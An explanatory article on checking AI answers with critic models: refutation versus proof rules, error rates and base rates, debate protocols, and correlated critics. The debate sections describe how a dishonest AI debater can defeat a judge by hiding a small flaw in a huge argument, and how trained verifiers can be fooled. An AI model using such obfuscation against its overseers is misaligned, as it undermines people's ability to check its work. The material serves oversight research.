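# Critic-based verification of AI answers: accepting what is not refuted, requiring proof, and the errors critics miss

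## Two rules for accepting an answer, and the errors each can make

Critic-based verification is a way to check an AI model's answers when no answer key exists. One model produces an answer, a second searches it for flaws, and a person or another model decides whether the flaws are real. Companies use the method to review computer code, and developers use it to reward models during training. The need for it grows with the volume of work to check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's automatic code reviewer and observe that coding systems soon produce more than people can review carefully.

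The *answerer* is the model that produces the answer; papers also call it the generator, solver, prover or proposer. The *critic* is a model that looks for flaws in the answer, or that rules it correct or incorrect without an answer key. "Verifier" and "reviewer" are other common names for it. The *judge*, a person or a model, decides whether the critic's objection holds and whether to accept the answer. In many systems the critic is also the judge, and its verdict alone determines whether the answer is accepted.

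### One program, two rules

Suppose someone asks the answerer for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and it returns forty lines of code and claims they sort every list. Nobody can confirm this by testing every list, because there are infinitely many. The critic looks for a list on which the program fails. Say it finds that the program turns 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3. It gives this list to the judge, who runs the program once and sees that a 1 is missing. A failing list like this is a *witness*, a specific piece of evidence that the answer is wrong, which the judge can check without understanding the code.

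The harder case is the one in which the critic comes back with nothing. Two rules are available for it.

- The *accept-unless-refuted rule*: the judge accepts the answer if, when the allotted time runs out, no objection to it has held up.
- The *proof-required rule*: the judge accepts the answer only if someone supplies a positive proof that it is correct, and the proof passes a check.

For the sorting program, a proof is an argument that covers every possible list, usually written in a formal language so that another program can check each step. If after an hour the critic has found no failing list and the answerer has found no proof, the two rules give opposite verdicts on the same evidence. The first accepts the program because it has not been refuted, and the second rejects it because it has not been proved.

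Published systems use both defaults. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) rank models on mathematics with the first rule, which counts an answer as correct if no rival model produces a claim of error that stands up to checking within a fixed budget. They acknowledge that such an answer has only survived scrutiny. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) have the answerer break its case into three to five checkable sub-claims, which a critic may challenge one at a time. If the critic keeps challenging until the turns run out, the attempt ends in rejection. This is the default of the proof-required rule, although a few sub-claims fall far short of a proof.

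A judge also needs a default for objections that it can neither uphold nor dismiss. Marro and colleagues leave such cases out of the scoring, which works for a benchmark but not for someone who has to decide whether to run the program. Under the accept-unless-refuted rule as stated above, an unresolved objection doesn't stop the answer from being accepted.

The sorting program TimSort has been judged by both rules. Tim Peters wrote it for Python in 2002, and it later became the default sort in Java and Android as well, on billions of machines. For about a decade it was accepted, as most software is, because nobody had an unresolved objection to it. Then in 2013 a group that included de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove it correct and failed because the program had a bug.

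TimSort cuts a list into stretches that are already in order, records their lengths, and merges stretches as it goes. The space for this record is limited, and is sure to be enough only if each length exceeds the sum of the next two. The program checked this condition only for the latest lengths. For example, if the recorded lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20 and a new stretch of 30 arrives, the program merges 25 and 20 because 25 is less than 20 + 30. That leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three lengths satisfy the condition (80 exceeds 75), so the merging stops, even though 120 no longer exceeds 80 + 45. With enough violations of this kind, the record outgrows its space and the program crashes. The researchers built an input that causes this crash. They also repaired the program by having it check one length further back, and proved the repaired version correct with a verification tool called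 KeY. The proof took more than two million inference steps and thousands of manual ones.

TimSort shows the value of requiring proof, but the rule can also reject a correct program, as it would have done with another sorting program in Java's library, a version of quicksort. In *Proving JDK’s Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich report that they used KeY to prove this program correct, although one of the conditions written into its source code turned out to be false. Until they finished, the proof-required rule would have rejected it along with TimSort.

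### Soundness and completeness

Acceptance is *sound* if every accepted answer is correct, and *complete* if every correct answer is accepted. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines these properties using sets. If Y is the set of correct programs for a given problem and Z is the set that the checker accepts, the checker is sound on that problem if Z lies inside Y, and complete if Y lies inside Z. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A *soundness error* is accepting a wrong answer, and a *completeness error* is rejecting a correct one.

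Suppose the judge upholds an objection only when the objection is valid. The accept-unless-refuted rule then never rejects a correct answer, because there is no valid objection to one. This makes the rule complete, but its soundness depends entirely on the critic's ability to find flaws. For example, the faulty sorting program fails on some list, but the critic has to find that list. Under the proof-required rule, if the checker passes only valid proofs, no wrong answer is accepted. That rule is therefore sound, and its completeness depends on the answerer's ability to find proofs.

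This picture assumes that a wrong answer has a witness to find, which is not always true in practice. Marro and colleagues limit their method to fields in which a counterexample or a failing test can locate an error, and they exclude matters of taste and claims that merely assert something exists. A critic who doubts that an object exists may have no single counterexample to offer.

An answer that passes a set of tests has survived criticism, with the objections fixed in advance, but people applying the rule that requires proof sometimes treat the passed tests as a proof. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a program that should recognise prime numbers, where the only test is that the input 3 must return "true". A program that returns "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else passes, even though it rejects every other prime.

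A genuine proof checker avoids this, but no engineering can make it complete, meaning able to accept every correct answer. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no general-purpose analysis of programs in a full programming language can be both sound and complete. Verus, the checker that Wilf and colleagues use for Rust programs, is sound with respect to the specification and therefore rejects some correct programs. The answerer can often get such a program accepted by adding annotations that guide the checker through the argument, so finding the proof is a separate task from finding the program.

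A wrong answer can still be accepted if the specification is incomplete, because the proof only shows that the answer meets the specification. For example, if the formal specification of sorting requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers in training, makes the same point about Lean, a language for formal proofs. Lean's checker can certify the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the person who posed the problem meant.

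Real judges uphold some bad objections, so in practice each rule makes both errors. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong answers that a critic passes, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that it rejects. A proof check has the same two rates, but its false alarm rate is usually the higher one.

The terms soundness and completeness come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier by answering its challenges. Sedoc and colleagues explain that the chance of either error in such proofs shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but they do not claim those guarantees for language models. A model acting as the prover may argue persuasively for a wrong answer, and a model acting as the verifier may overlook a good challenge or press a spurious one, so the rates of both errors have to be measured.

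Which error matters more depends on what happens after a step is accepted or rejected. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies checkers that go through a chain of reasoning step by step. If the checker accepts a wrong step (a soundness error), everything after it builds on the mistake. If it rejects a right one (a completeness error), the system can often ask the answerer to try again. This favours strictness, but a checker that must never accept a wrong step has to reject every step that isn't certain to be right. The paper constructs cases in which tolerating one more soundness error removes an arbitrarily large number of completeness errors. Asking again also doesn't help when the answerer has the right answer but cannot prove it.

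### A thousand answers

How far a user can trust an accepted answer depends on the two error rates and on the *base rate*, the share of answers that were correct to begin with. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 700 are correct. A critic with a 30% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate accepts 665 of the 700 correct answers and 90 of the 300 wrong ones, so 12% of the answers it accepts are wrong. A proof check that passes 60% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones accepts 420 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, so 0.7% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

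Now give the same critic and the same proof check a batch in which only 200 of the 1,000 answers are correct.

| Batch | Check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted | Right answers turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 right, 300 wrong | Critic | 665 | 90 | 12% | 35 |
| 700 right, 300 wrong | Proof check | 420 | 3 | 0.7% | 280 |
| 200 right, 800 wrong | Critic | 190 | 240 | 56% | 10 |
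| 200 right, 800 wrong | Proof check | 120 | 8 | 6% | 80 |

The critic is no worse at its job in the second batch, yet most of what it accepts is now wrong. The arithmetic is simplest in odds. Write the batch as a ratio of wrong answers to right ones. Checking multiplies that ratio by

miss rate ÷ (1 − false alarm rate).

Acceptance by the critic multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 0.30 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.32, which is roughly a threefold cut. For the proof check, the multiplier is 0.01 ÷ 0.60, a sixtyfold cut. If the odds of error start at 3 to 7, either rule reduces them to a tolerable level. If they start at 4 to 1, an answer the critic accepts is still more likely wrong than right. This is true for this critic whenever the answerer is right less than 24% of the time. People turn to critics when they have no answer key, and in those cases they also don't know how often the answerer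 is right.

The critic can still be the better choice, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does. In the first batch, it accepts 245 more right answers than the proof check but also 87 more wrong ones, so it is better if a wrong answer does less than about 2.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. In the second batch, it accepts 70 more right answers and 232 more wrong ones, and the threshold drops to 0.3.

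*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. It estimates how much accuracy improves if the answerer keeps trying until the critic accepts an answer. The invented critic's gain is 18 percentage points in the first batch and 24 in the second, although its accepted answers are less likely to be correct in the second. A large gain is therefore weak evidence that a given accepted answer is correct.

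The invented rates are close to measured ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on a set of competition mathematics problems in which a language model acting as checker passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. On the same problems, a rule-based program that compared each answer with the known solution passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, mostly because it failed to match equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5. Models tend to be more lenient than programs, but there are exceptions. One model trained to score mathematical answers passed 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, nearly the same rates as the invented proof check, although it used no proofs.

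Writing a checker also seems to make models stricter. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones.

A low enough multiplier makes the base rate nearly irrelevant. *FormaFin* (2026) checks models' answers to questions about financial covenants, the conditions attached to a loan. It turns each question into a formula and accepts an answer only if it matches the formula's result. Questions that the formula cannot settle count as failures. The models answered between 24.1% and 97.0% of questions correctly, but between 99.0% (for the weakest model) and 99.9% of their accepted answers were correct.

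The example is simplified because it holds the critic's error rates fixed while the base rate changes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers and found that strong answerers make errors that are harder to detect. If only 200 answers are right because the answerer is weak, the critic will probably miss fewer than 30% of the wrong ones, so less than 56% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If only 200 are right because the questions are hard, the wrong share may be higher than 56%. On harder problems, Zhou and colleagues saw no clear change in how many errors the critics caught, but the critics recognised fewer of the correct answers. If the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 30%, the wrong share of the accepted answers rises from 56% to 63%.

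Base rates also matter when almost everything is right. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models spot invented references in scientific papers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the invented references and flagged 5.0% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references are invented, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for a conference, then among 1,000 references the model would flag about 10 of the 20 invented ones and 49 genuine ones. Anyone following up the flags would find that about five in six were wrong. The 10 invented references it missed would make up only about 1% of those it passed, so someone who read only the accepted references would think it an excellent critic.

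### Reading the papers' measures

Few papers report miss rates and false alarm rates under those names. Most use classification terms, whose meaning depends on what "positive" stands for, and papers define it in two ways. Lu and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Gupta and Joshi all call a correct answer positive. Kim and colleagues call an invented reference positive, because the tool is meant to find them. In code review, too, "positive" usually means a flagged bug.

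| Measure | If "positive" means a correct answer | If "positive" means a flagged error |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, or recall | 1 − false alarm rate | 1 − miss rate |
| True negative rate | 1 − miss rate | 1 − false alarm rate |
| False positive rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
| False negative rate | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
| Precision | Share of accepted answers that are right | Share of flags that point to a real error |

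A reader who mixes up the columns will mistake a strict critic for a lenient one, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 had a false positive rate of 70%, meaning that it flagged most genuine references. In Lu and colleagues' convention, the same figure would mean that a critic accepted most wrong answers.

Unlike the other measures in the table, precision depends on the base rate, so converting it into a miss rate or a false alarm rate requires knowing how many answers were right. Trębacz and colleagues write that they gave up some recall in their code reviewer to gain precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that often raises false alarms. In the terms used here, they accepted a higher miss rate so that a larger share of the comments would be worth reading. This also makes a review without comments weaker evidence that the code is sound, and they warn against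 treating a clean review as a guarantee.

Recall in code review usually measures the share of bugs found, not the share of faulty programs caught. A reviewer that finds 70% of bugs will pass 30% of the programs that contain exactly one. A program with three bugs passes only if the reviewer misses all of them, which would happen less than 3% of the time if the misses were independent. The faulty programs that reach users after such a review will therefore tend to have a single bug.

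## What complexity theory says about refuting and proving

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. It also sorts claims by how easily someone can prove or refute them, which strongly affects whether it is better to accept a claim unless a critic refutes it or to require proof.

If a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share one, a colouring proves it, and the judge can check the colouring one border at a time. Questions like this, where every true claim has a short proof, form the class *NP*. The claim "this program never crashes", for a program whose inputs and running time have a fixed limit, is different. If it is false, a single input that crashes the program refutes it, and the judge has to run the program only once. Questions where every false claim has a short refutation form the class *coNP*.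 A proof or refutation is short if its length and the time needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim.

The proof-required rule works well for the map problem. An answerer who has coloured the map can hand over the colouring, so the judge will reject few correct answers. Under the accept-unless-refuted rule, a critic who rightly believes that three colours are too few may have nothing to show the judge. Some maps do have a short refutation. Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany all border one another, so any map that includes them needs a fourth colour. But other maps can't be coloured with three colours for reasons spread over the whole map, and nobody knows how to give a short refutation for every one of them. Most complexity theorists believe that some of these maps have no short refutation, which would mean that NP and coNP are different classes,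 but nobody has proved it.

The reverse is true for the program. The critic needs only one bad input, while a proof has to cover every input and may be very long, like the two-million-step proof for the repaired TimSort. The accept-unless-refuted rule fits such claims if the critic can find the refutation, but the definition of coNP doesn't guarantee that it can. For example, a single division can refute the claim that a 600-digit number has no factor between two given bounds, but nobody knows a fast way to find the number to divide by.

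As far as anyone knows, some claims have neither a short proof nor a short refutation. One example is "There is a delivery schedule that still works if any tenth of the roads close." Naming the schedule doesn't prove the claim, because the judge would still have to check it against every combination of closures. Finding a combination that ruins one schedule doesn't refute the claim, because a different schedule might still work.

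### Answers that survive criticism

Marro and colleagues' benchmark suits fields in which wrong answers have short refutations. They call these fields *witness-admitting*, and mathematics is their main example. A mathematician can often tell whether one step of a 50-page proof follows from the step before it, even if nobody can confirm that the whole proof is valid.

Marro and colleagues call an answer *critique-resilient* if it survives criticism. Whether it does depends on the critics, the judge and the budget, so the same answer can pass with one set of critics and fail with a stronger one. They count this as an advantage because they can reuse old questions with new critics instead of writing new ones.

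A critic can make three types of claim. An incorrectness claim points to a specific error, such as a contradiction. An ill-posedness claim is an objection to the question, for example because a key term is undefined. If the judge upholds it, the question no longer counts toward the score. An obscurity claim is an objection that the answer leaves out too much to check within the budget. The critic must name the gap, such as a major unjustified step.

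If the judge upholds an obscurity claim, the answerer loses, even if the answer is right. This rule returns part of the burden of proof to the answerer. Without it, the safest reply to a hard question would be a bare "yes", which contains no step for a critic to attack. The rule sacrifices some completeness, because a critic can now validly object to a correct answer that has a large gap.

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote a question and its own answer in each of 44 fields of mathematics, and the question counted only if that answer withstood criticism from the other models. The other models then answered the question, and the model that wrote it accepted each answer or objected to it. A panel of the remaining models ruled on the objections, and people decided the cases on which the panel was not unanimous. The question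 writers objected to 618 of the 1,819 answers. The panel upheld 566 of these objections and rejected only 10, so most objections were sound. The other 1,201 answers were accepted without any judge reviewing them.

When the critic doesn't refute an answer, either the question was easy or the critic missed an error, and the outcome of the game is the same either way. Marro and colleagues therefore give each model one score for both writing hard questions and finding errors, instead of scoring critics separately.

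Marro and colleagues separately tested whether criticising is easier than answering. They used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, in place of an answer key. The eight models answered between 16% and 99% of the questions correctly, as judged by GPT-5.4, and as critics they agreed with it on 88% to 96% of critiques. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on only 15.7% of its answers but agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.3% of critiques. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

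These agreement figures can hide missed errors. If GPT-5.4 overlooks the same error as the critic, the miss counts as a success. Agreement also combines misses with false alarms, and it depends on the share of answers that are right. If 95% are right, a critic that accepts everything scores 95% while missing every error. This may inflate GPT-3.5 Turbo's score in particular. Only 8 of its 44 questions passed the first stage, which left it at most 56 answers to judge in the second. Those answers all came from stronger models, and the questions were easy enough that GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered them acceptably itself.

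Marro and colleagues also looked for surviving answers that contradict each other, since at least one answer in each such pair must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found 160 contradictions among 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question, or 4.2%. When one of the two answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share was 14.5% to 18.3%, and when both came from the four strongest models, it was at most 0.4%. Marro and colleagues read this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as models improve. Strong models that shared errors would produce the same pattern, though, because two answers with the same mistake don't contradict each other.

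### Debate as repeated refutation

Two opponents can settle the claim about the delivery schedule in two moves, even though it has no short proof or refutation. The answerer names a schedule, the critic names the roads to close, and the judge checks whether the schedule still works with those roads closed. If the claim is true, the answerer can name a schedule that no closures ruin, and if it is false, the critic can name closures that ruin any schedule the answerer picks.

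*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems to argue in this way in front of a human judge. To find out which questions such a debate could settle, the paper replaces the human with a fast program H, which reads the question q and all the moves and gives a verdict. The answerer needs at least one move (∃, "there exists") that works against every reply by the critic (∀, "for all"). Each further move adds another ∃ or ∀.

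| Moves | When the claim is true | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P, questions the judge can answer alone |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, which includes the delivery schedule |
| A number that grows with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

A coNP claim is a debate in which only the critic moves. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with memory limited to a fixed power of the question's length, however long it takes. It includes both NP and coNP. If a claim belongs to PSPACE, so does its negation, so in a debate with enough moves it no longer matters whether a claim is easier to prove or to refute.

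Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose the answerer claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The answerer has to say how the 26 divide between the two halves of the range, perhaps 16 below 50 and 10 above. Because the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. The critic picks the lower half, which contains 15 primes, and the answerer has to divide the claimed 16 in the same way. After seven such splits, the dispute is about a single number, say 49, which the answerer is now committed to calling prime. The judge can divide it by 7 to see that it isn't. About 330 splits are enough to settle a dispute over the number of primes below a 100-digit number.

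To win, the critic must every time pick a half that contains an error. A critic who knows the true counts can do this easily. Irving and colleagues give both debaters unlimited computing power and limit only the judge. They describe the link to complexity classes as an analogy. They write that whether debate works in practice depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can show.

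### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debates between people soon put this in doubt. In 2019 a team at OpenAI had people debate physics puzzles in front of judges who didn't know the subject. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains that the team in effect used the accept-unless-refuted rule. A dishonest debater could exploit this rule by making a very large argument with a small flaw in it. The opponent might know that there was a flaw somewhere but lose because they couldn't point to it, as the rule required.

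Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater says that it has prime factors, and supports this with a test that detects whether a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater says that it has none, and argues in two steps that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one step is false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could reliably identify the false step could find the factors by doing so for different values of X.

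The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, that one of its steps must be wrong but it is hard to say which. The judge then has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains an error. Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step dishonest argument is false, a judge who checks 20 steps will find it 2% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 would defeat a debate, because the judge could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing it. They were more worried by the physics puzzles, since it seemed possible to construct obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they were studying. In such an argument, the debater supports the wrong answer with a relevant-sounding subclaim that has about an even chance of being true, then supports that subclaim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater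 is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost any answer. The debater doesn't know which assumptions are false either, so questioning doesn't expose them.

They conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only what the debaters could have verified with their own resources. The class of problems that debate can settle then shrinks from PSPACE to *MA*, which is much like NP except that the judge may use random choices when checking a proof. The answerer therefore needs a proof of manageable length, which refutation had seemed to make unnecessary.

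*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows how to reduce the human effort needed within this limit. In the simplest version of the method, the answerer writes out the whole argument, the critic names one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs little more computing time than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, so a lawyer might read a few sentences of a contract to settle a dispute about all of it. If people's judgements vary, the number depends on how much small changes in those judgements affect the result. People take part only during training. After that, users trust the answer unless the critic points out a flaw.

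The critic can find any flaw in such an argument by checking it step by step. But the answerer has to write out every step in a form that a person could judge. For a programming task, this would mean documenting how and why each piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long for a model to produce, even if the model's own reasoning was short.

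### Making the answerer find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) offers another reply to obfuscated arguments, which is to change who has to find the error. In *prover-estimator debate*, the answerer breaks the claim into subclaims, and the critic estimates how likely each one is to be true, without having to point to a false step. The answerer must then say where the critic's estimates are off, and whether they are too high or too low. The debate continues on a subclaim the answerer picks, and a human judges the last one. The answerer's reward grows with the critic's error, but only if the answerer named the right direction.

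Suppose a dishonest answerer offers ten subclaims and neither side knows which one is false. The critic gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the answerer picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the answerer obfuscates again in the next round, the critic is off by about one point. The answerer therefore gains almost nothing by obfuscating. If neither side can find a flaw, the critic wins, whereas in the OpenAI debates the answerer would have won.

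Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the critic can always find estimates that the answerer can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than the answerer. The critic's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so each round must have few subclaims. The result applies to questions whose correct answer has a checkable proof, whether it is "yes" or "no", and it protects against wrong answers on average over many questions.

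To win with a correct answer, the answerer must know the truth of every subclaim that comes up, and the argument must be *stable*. This means that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the authors found and fixed the error.)

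If 66 of 99 studies support a drug, at least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the claim that most of the studies support it. That is about one in four, so ρ is about 4. If the conclusion needed all 99 studies to be right, one error could overturn it, and ρ would be 99. The critic can defeat an unstable argument by doubting every part of it a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their method will reject some correct answers because it cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones.

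A later paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), lets the critic object that an argument is unstable, meaning too sensitive to small errors. If the critic shows this, the answerer loses at once. For example, if the answerer says that 50 of 99 studies support the drug, a single faulty study would reverse the majority, and the critic would have to check all 50. If the argument isn't too sensitive, the critic picks one of its subclaims at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

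The critic in this version does not need to locate the error. If the overall claim is false, each random choice has at least a 1 in ρ chance of landing on a false subclaim. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and 300 debates expose it about 99% of the time. By comparison, if each claim split into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, a judge who checked everything would have 970,299 claims to check. The guarantee holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can only use human judgement by asking for it.

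The objection to sensitivity and the obscurity claim in Marro and colleagues' benchmark can both defeat a correct answer, because the critic wins by showing that the answer is too hard to check. The answerer is responsible for finding a better argument.

### Proofs without an opponent

Debate needs two models of similar ability, and one of them has to tell the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic and ask what a judge can learn from a single model that might be lying.

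The relevant complexity theory starts from interactive proofs. A standard illustration has a colour-blind judge and two balls that the answerer says have different colours. The judge hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place at random, and asks the answerer whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, the answerer can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

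Researchers have used this idea to train models. In a *prover-verifier game*, they train a verifier to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and a prover to convince the verifier. They hope the prover will learn to give answers that are easy to check, but a trained verifier can still be fooled. *Self-proving models*, introduced by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, offer a firmer guarantee. They apply the proof-required rule to a trained model, which gives an answer and then proves it to the judge in an interactive proof. As Chen and colleagues explain, the judge has the usual protection against wrong answers, whatever the model does. The guarantee that correct answers pass is weaker. It holds across a range of questions rather than for each one, so the model may fail to prove some correct answers.

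Self-proving models work for computations that already have an interactive proof. By a known theorem, every question in PSPACE has one, provided the judge has an exact mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has such a description of a lawyer deciding whether a clause is acceptable, so theorists treat the lawyer as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without showing how. Debate can still settle every question in PSPACE when the judge consults an oracle, but the theorem about interactive proofs, which use a single prover, no longer holds.

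No design can fully repair this. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that efficient interactive proofs cannot exist for all computations that use an oracle. Chen and colleagues explain why with a computation that consults the oracle many times and whose result depends on every reply. Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve all of them. If one clause is bad, a judge can find out only by asking the lawyer about that clause.

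Chen and colleagues avoid the result by assuming that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small share ε of the oracle's replies change. If the answerer's conclusion is false, more than that share of the replies behind it must be false, so a spot check is likely to find one.

In one version, the answerer first uses a cryptographic code to commit to a full list of questions and replies, which makes the list impractical to change later. The answerer then proves that the conclusion follows from this list, and the judge puts a random sample of the questions to the oracle. The sample size needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Suppose a conclusion rests on 10,000 human judgements and would hold even if 5% of them were wrong. If the conclusion is false, 90 random checks will find a false reply about 99% of the time. Ninety checks would also be enough for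 ten million judgements. In the contract with one bad clause, they would find that clause less than 1% of the time.

This version is secure only against an answerer with realistic computing power. Chen and colleagues have another version that is secure against any answerer but requires more work from the judge. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) adds new proofs for robust computations.

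Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their judgements doesn't mean much. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That works for a single question but not for the contract. If 11 people judge each of the 10,000 clauses, six false replies out of 110,000 can still change the outcome if they are all about the same clause.

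Li and colleagues show that robustness in this sense is a special case of the low sensitivity their method needs. So a second debater doesn't remove the difficulty with the contract. A long mathematical proof in ordinary language has the same difficulty, because one false step can ruin it and a person has to judge each step. Rewriting the proof in a formal language such as Lean removes the need for that judgement.

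## What probability theory says about adding critics, and a test of it

An obvious remedy for a critic that misses errors is to add more critics and accept an answer only if none of them objects. Suppose k critics check every answer, all with the same miss rate and the same false alarm rate. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a wrong answer which has fooled one critic is no more likely than any other wrong answer to fool the next. A wrong answer then survives with probability

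(miss rate)ᵏ.

A right answer is accepted only if none of the k critics raises a false alarm. The chance of rejecting it is at most k times the false alarm rate, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. This limit holds even if the critics aren't independent.

So the share of wrong answers that get through shrinks exponentially with k, while the share of right answers lost grows at most in proportion to k. With five critics like the invented one (30% miss rate, 5% false alarm rate), an average of 542 of the 700 right answers in the first batch and 0.7 of the 300 wrong ones would get through. Five mediocre critics would therefore beat the invented proof check, which accepts 420 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and proofs would rarely be needed.

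One such critic cuts the odds of error about threefold, and *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that each further independent critic cuts them by the same factor. The number of critics needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the desired reliability. Twelve of these critics would turn even odds that an answer is right into about a million to one, while still letting through 54% of the right answers. Even weak critics can achieve this kind of reduction, as long as each one passes right answers more often than wrong ones.

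Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove something similar for systems that build a solution step by step, with several critics checking each step. Their main proof assumes that the critics never reject a good step, which they describe as a convenient condition and not as a claim about real critics. It also assumes that each critic has at least some fixed chance of catching every bad step, however subtle. An average catch rate doesn't guarantee such a minimum, because a critic that catches 70% of errors overall may catch some kinds every time and others almost never.

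### Why later critics catch less

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes the case where some errors are harder to catch than others. Each wrong answer has its own miss rate α, the probability that a critic passes it. There are k critics, which may be k runs of one model or several models that share the same weaknesses.

Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right, and suppose for now that the critics raise no false alarms. All the right answers then survive, and they make up a share p₀ of the batch. A wrong answer with miss rate α survives k critics with probability αᵏ. The average of αᵏ over all the wrong answers is mₖ, so the surviving wrong answers make up a share (1 − p₀)mₖ of the batch. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

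rₖ = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)mₖ).

If every error has the same miss rate, mₖ is that rate to the power k, which is the independent case. If miss rates vary between errors, mₖ is larger than the kth power of the average miss rate for every k above 1.

Suppose there are 200 wrong answers. Half contain crude slips, which each critic misses 10% of the time, and half contain subtle errors, which each critic misses 50% of the time, so the average miss rate is 30%. The first critic misses 10 of the crude errors and 50 of the subtle ones, catching 70% of the 200. The second critic catches 57% of the remaining 60, and the third catches 52% of what is left after that. The critics are equally good, but the catch rate falls because subtle errors make up a larger share of the wrong answers after each check.

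Han describes the variation with a single number, the correlation between two critics' verdicts on the same wrong answer:

correlation = variance of α ÷ (mean of α × (1 − mean of α)).

It is 0 if all errors are equally hard to catch, and 1 if critics always catch some errors and never catch the rest. In Han's main example, half the answers are right, the mean miss rate is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.3. The miss rates follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For 1,000 answers, the formula gives these results:

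| Critics | Wrong answers left, if independent | Right share of accepted, if independent | Wrong answers left, correlation 0.3 | Right share of accepted, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 76.9% | 150 | 76.9% |
| 2 | 45 | 91.7% | 77 | 86.7% |
| 3 | 14 | 97.4% | 48 | 91.3% |
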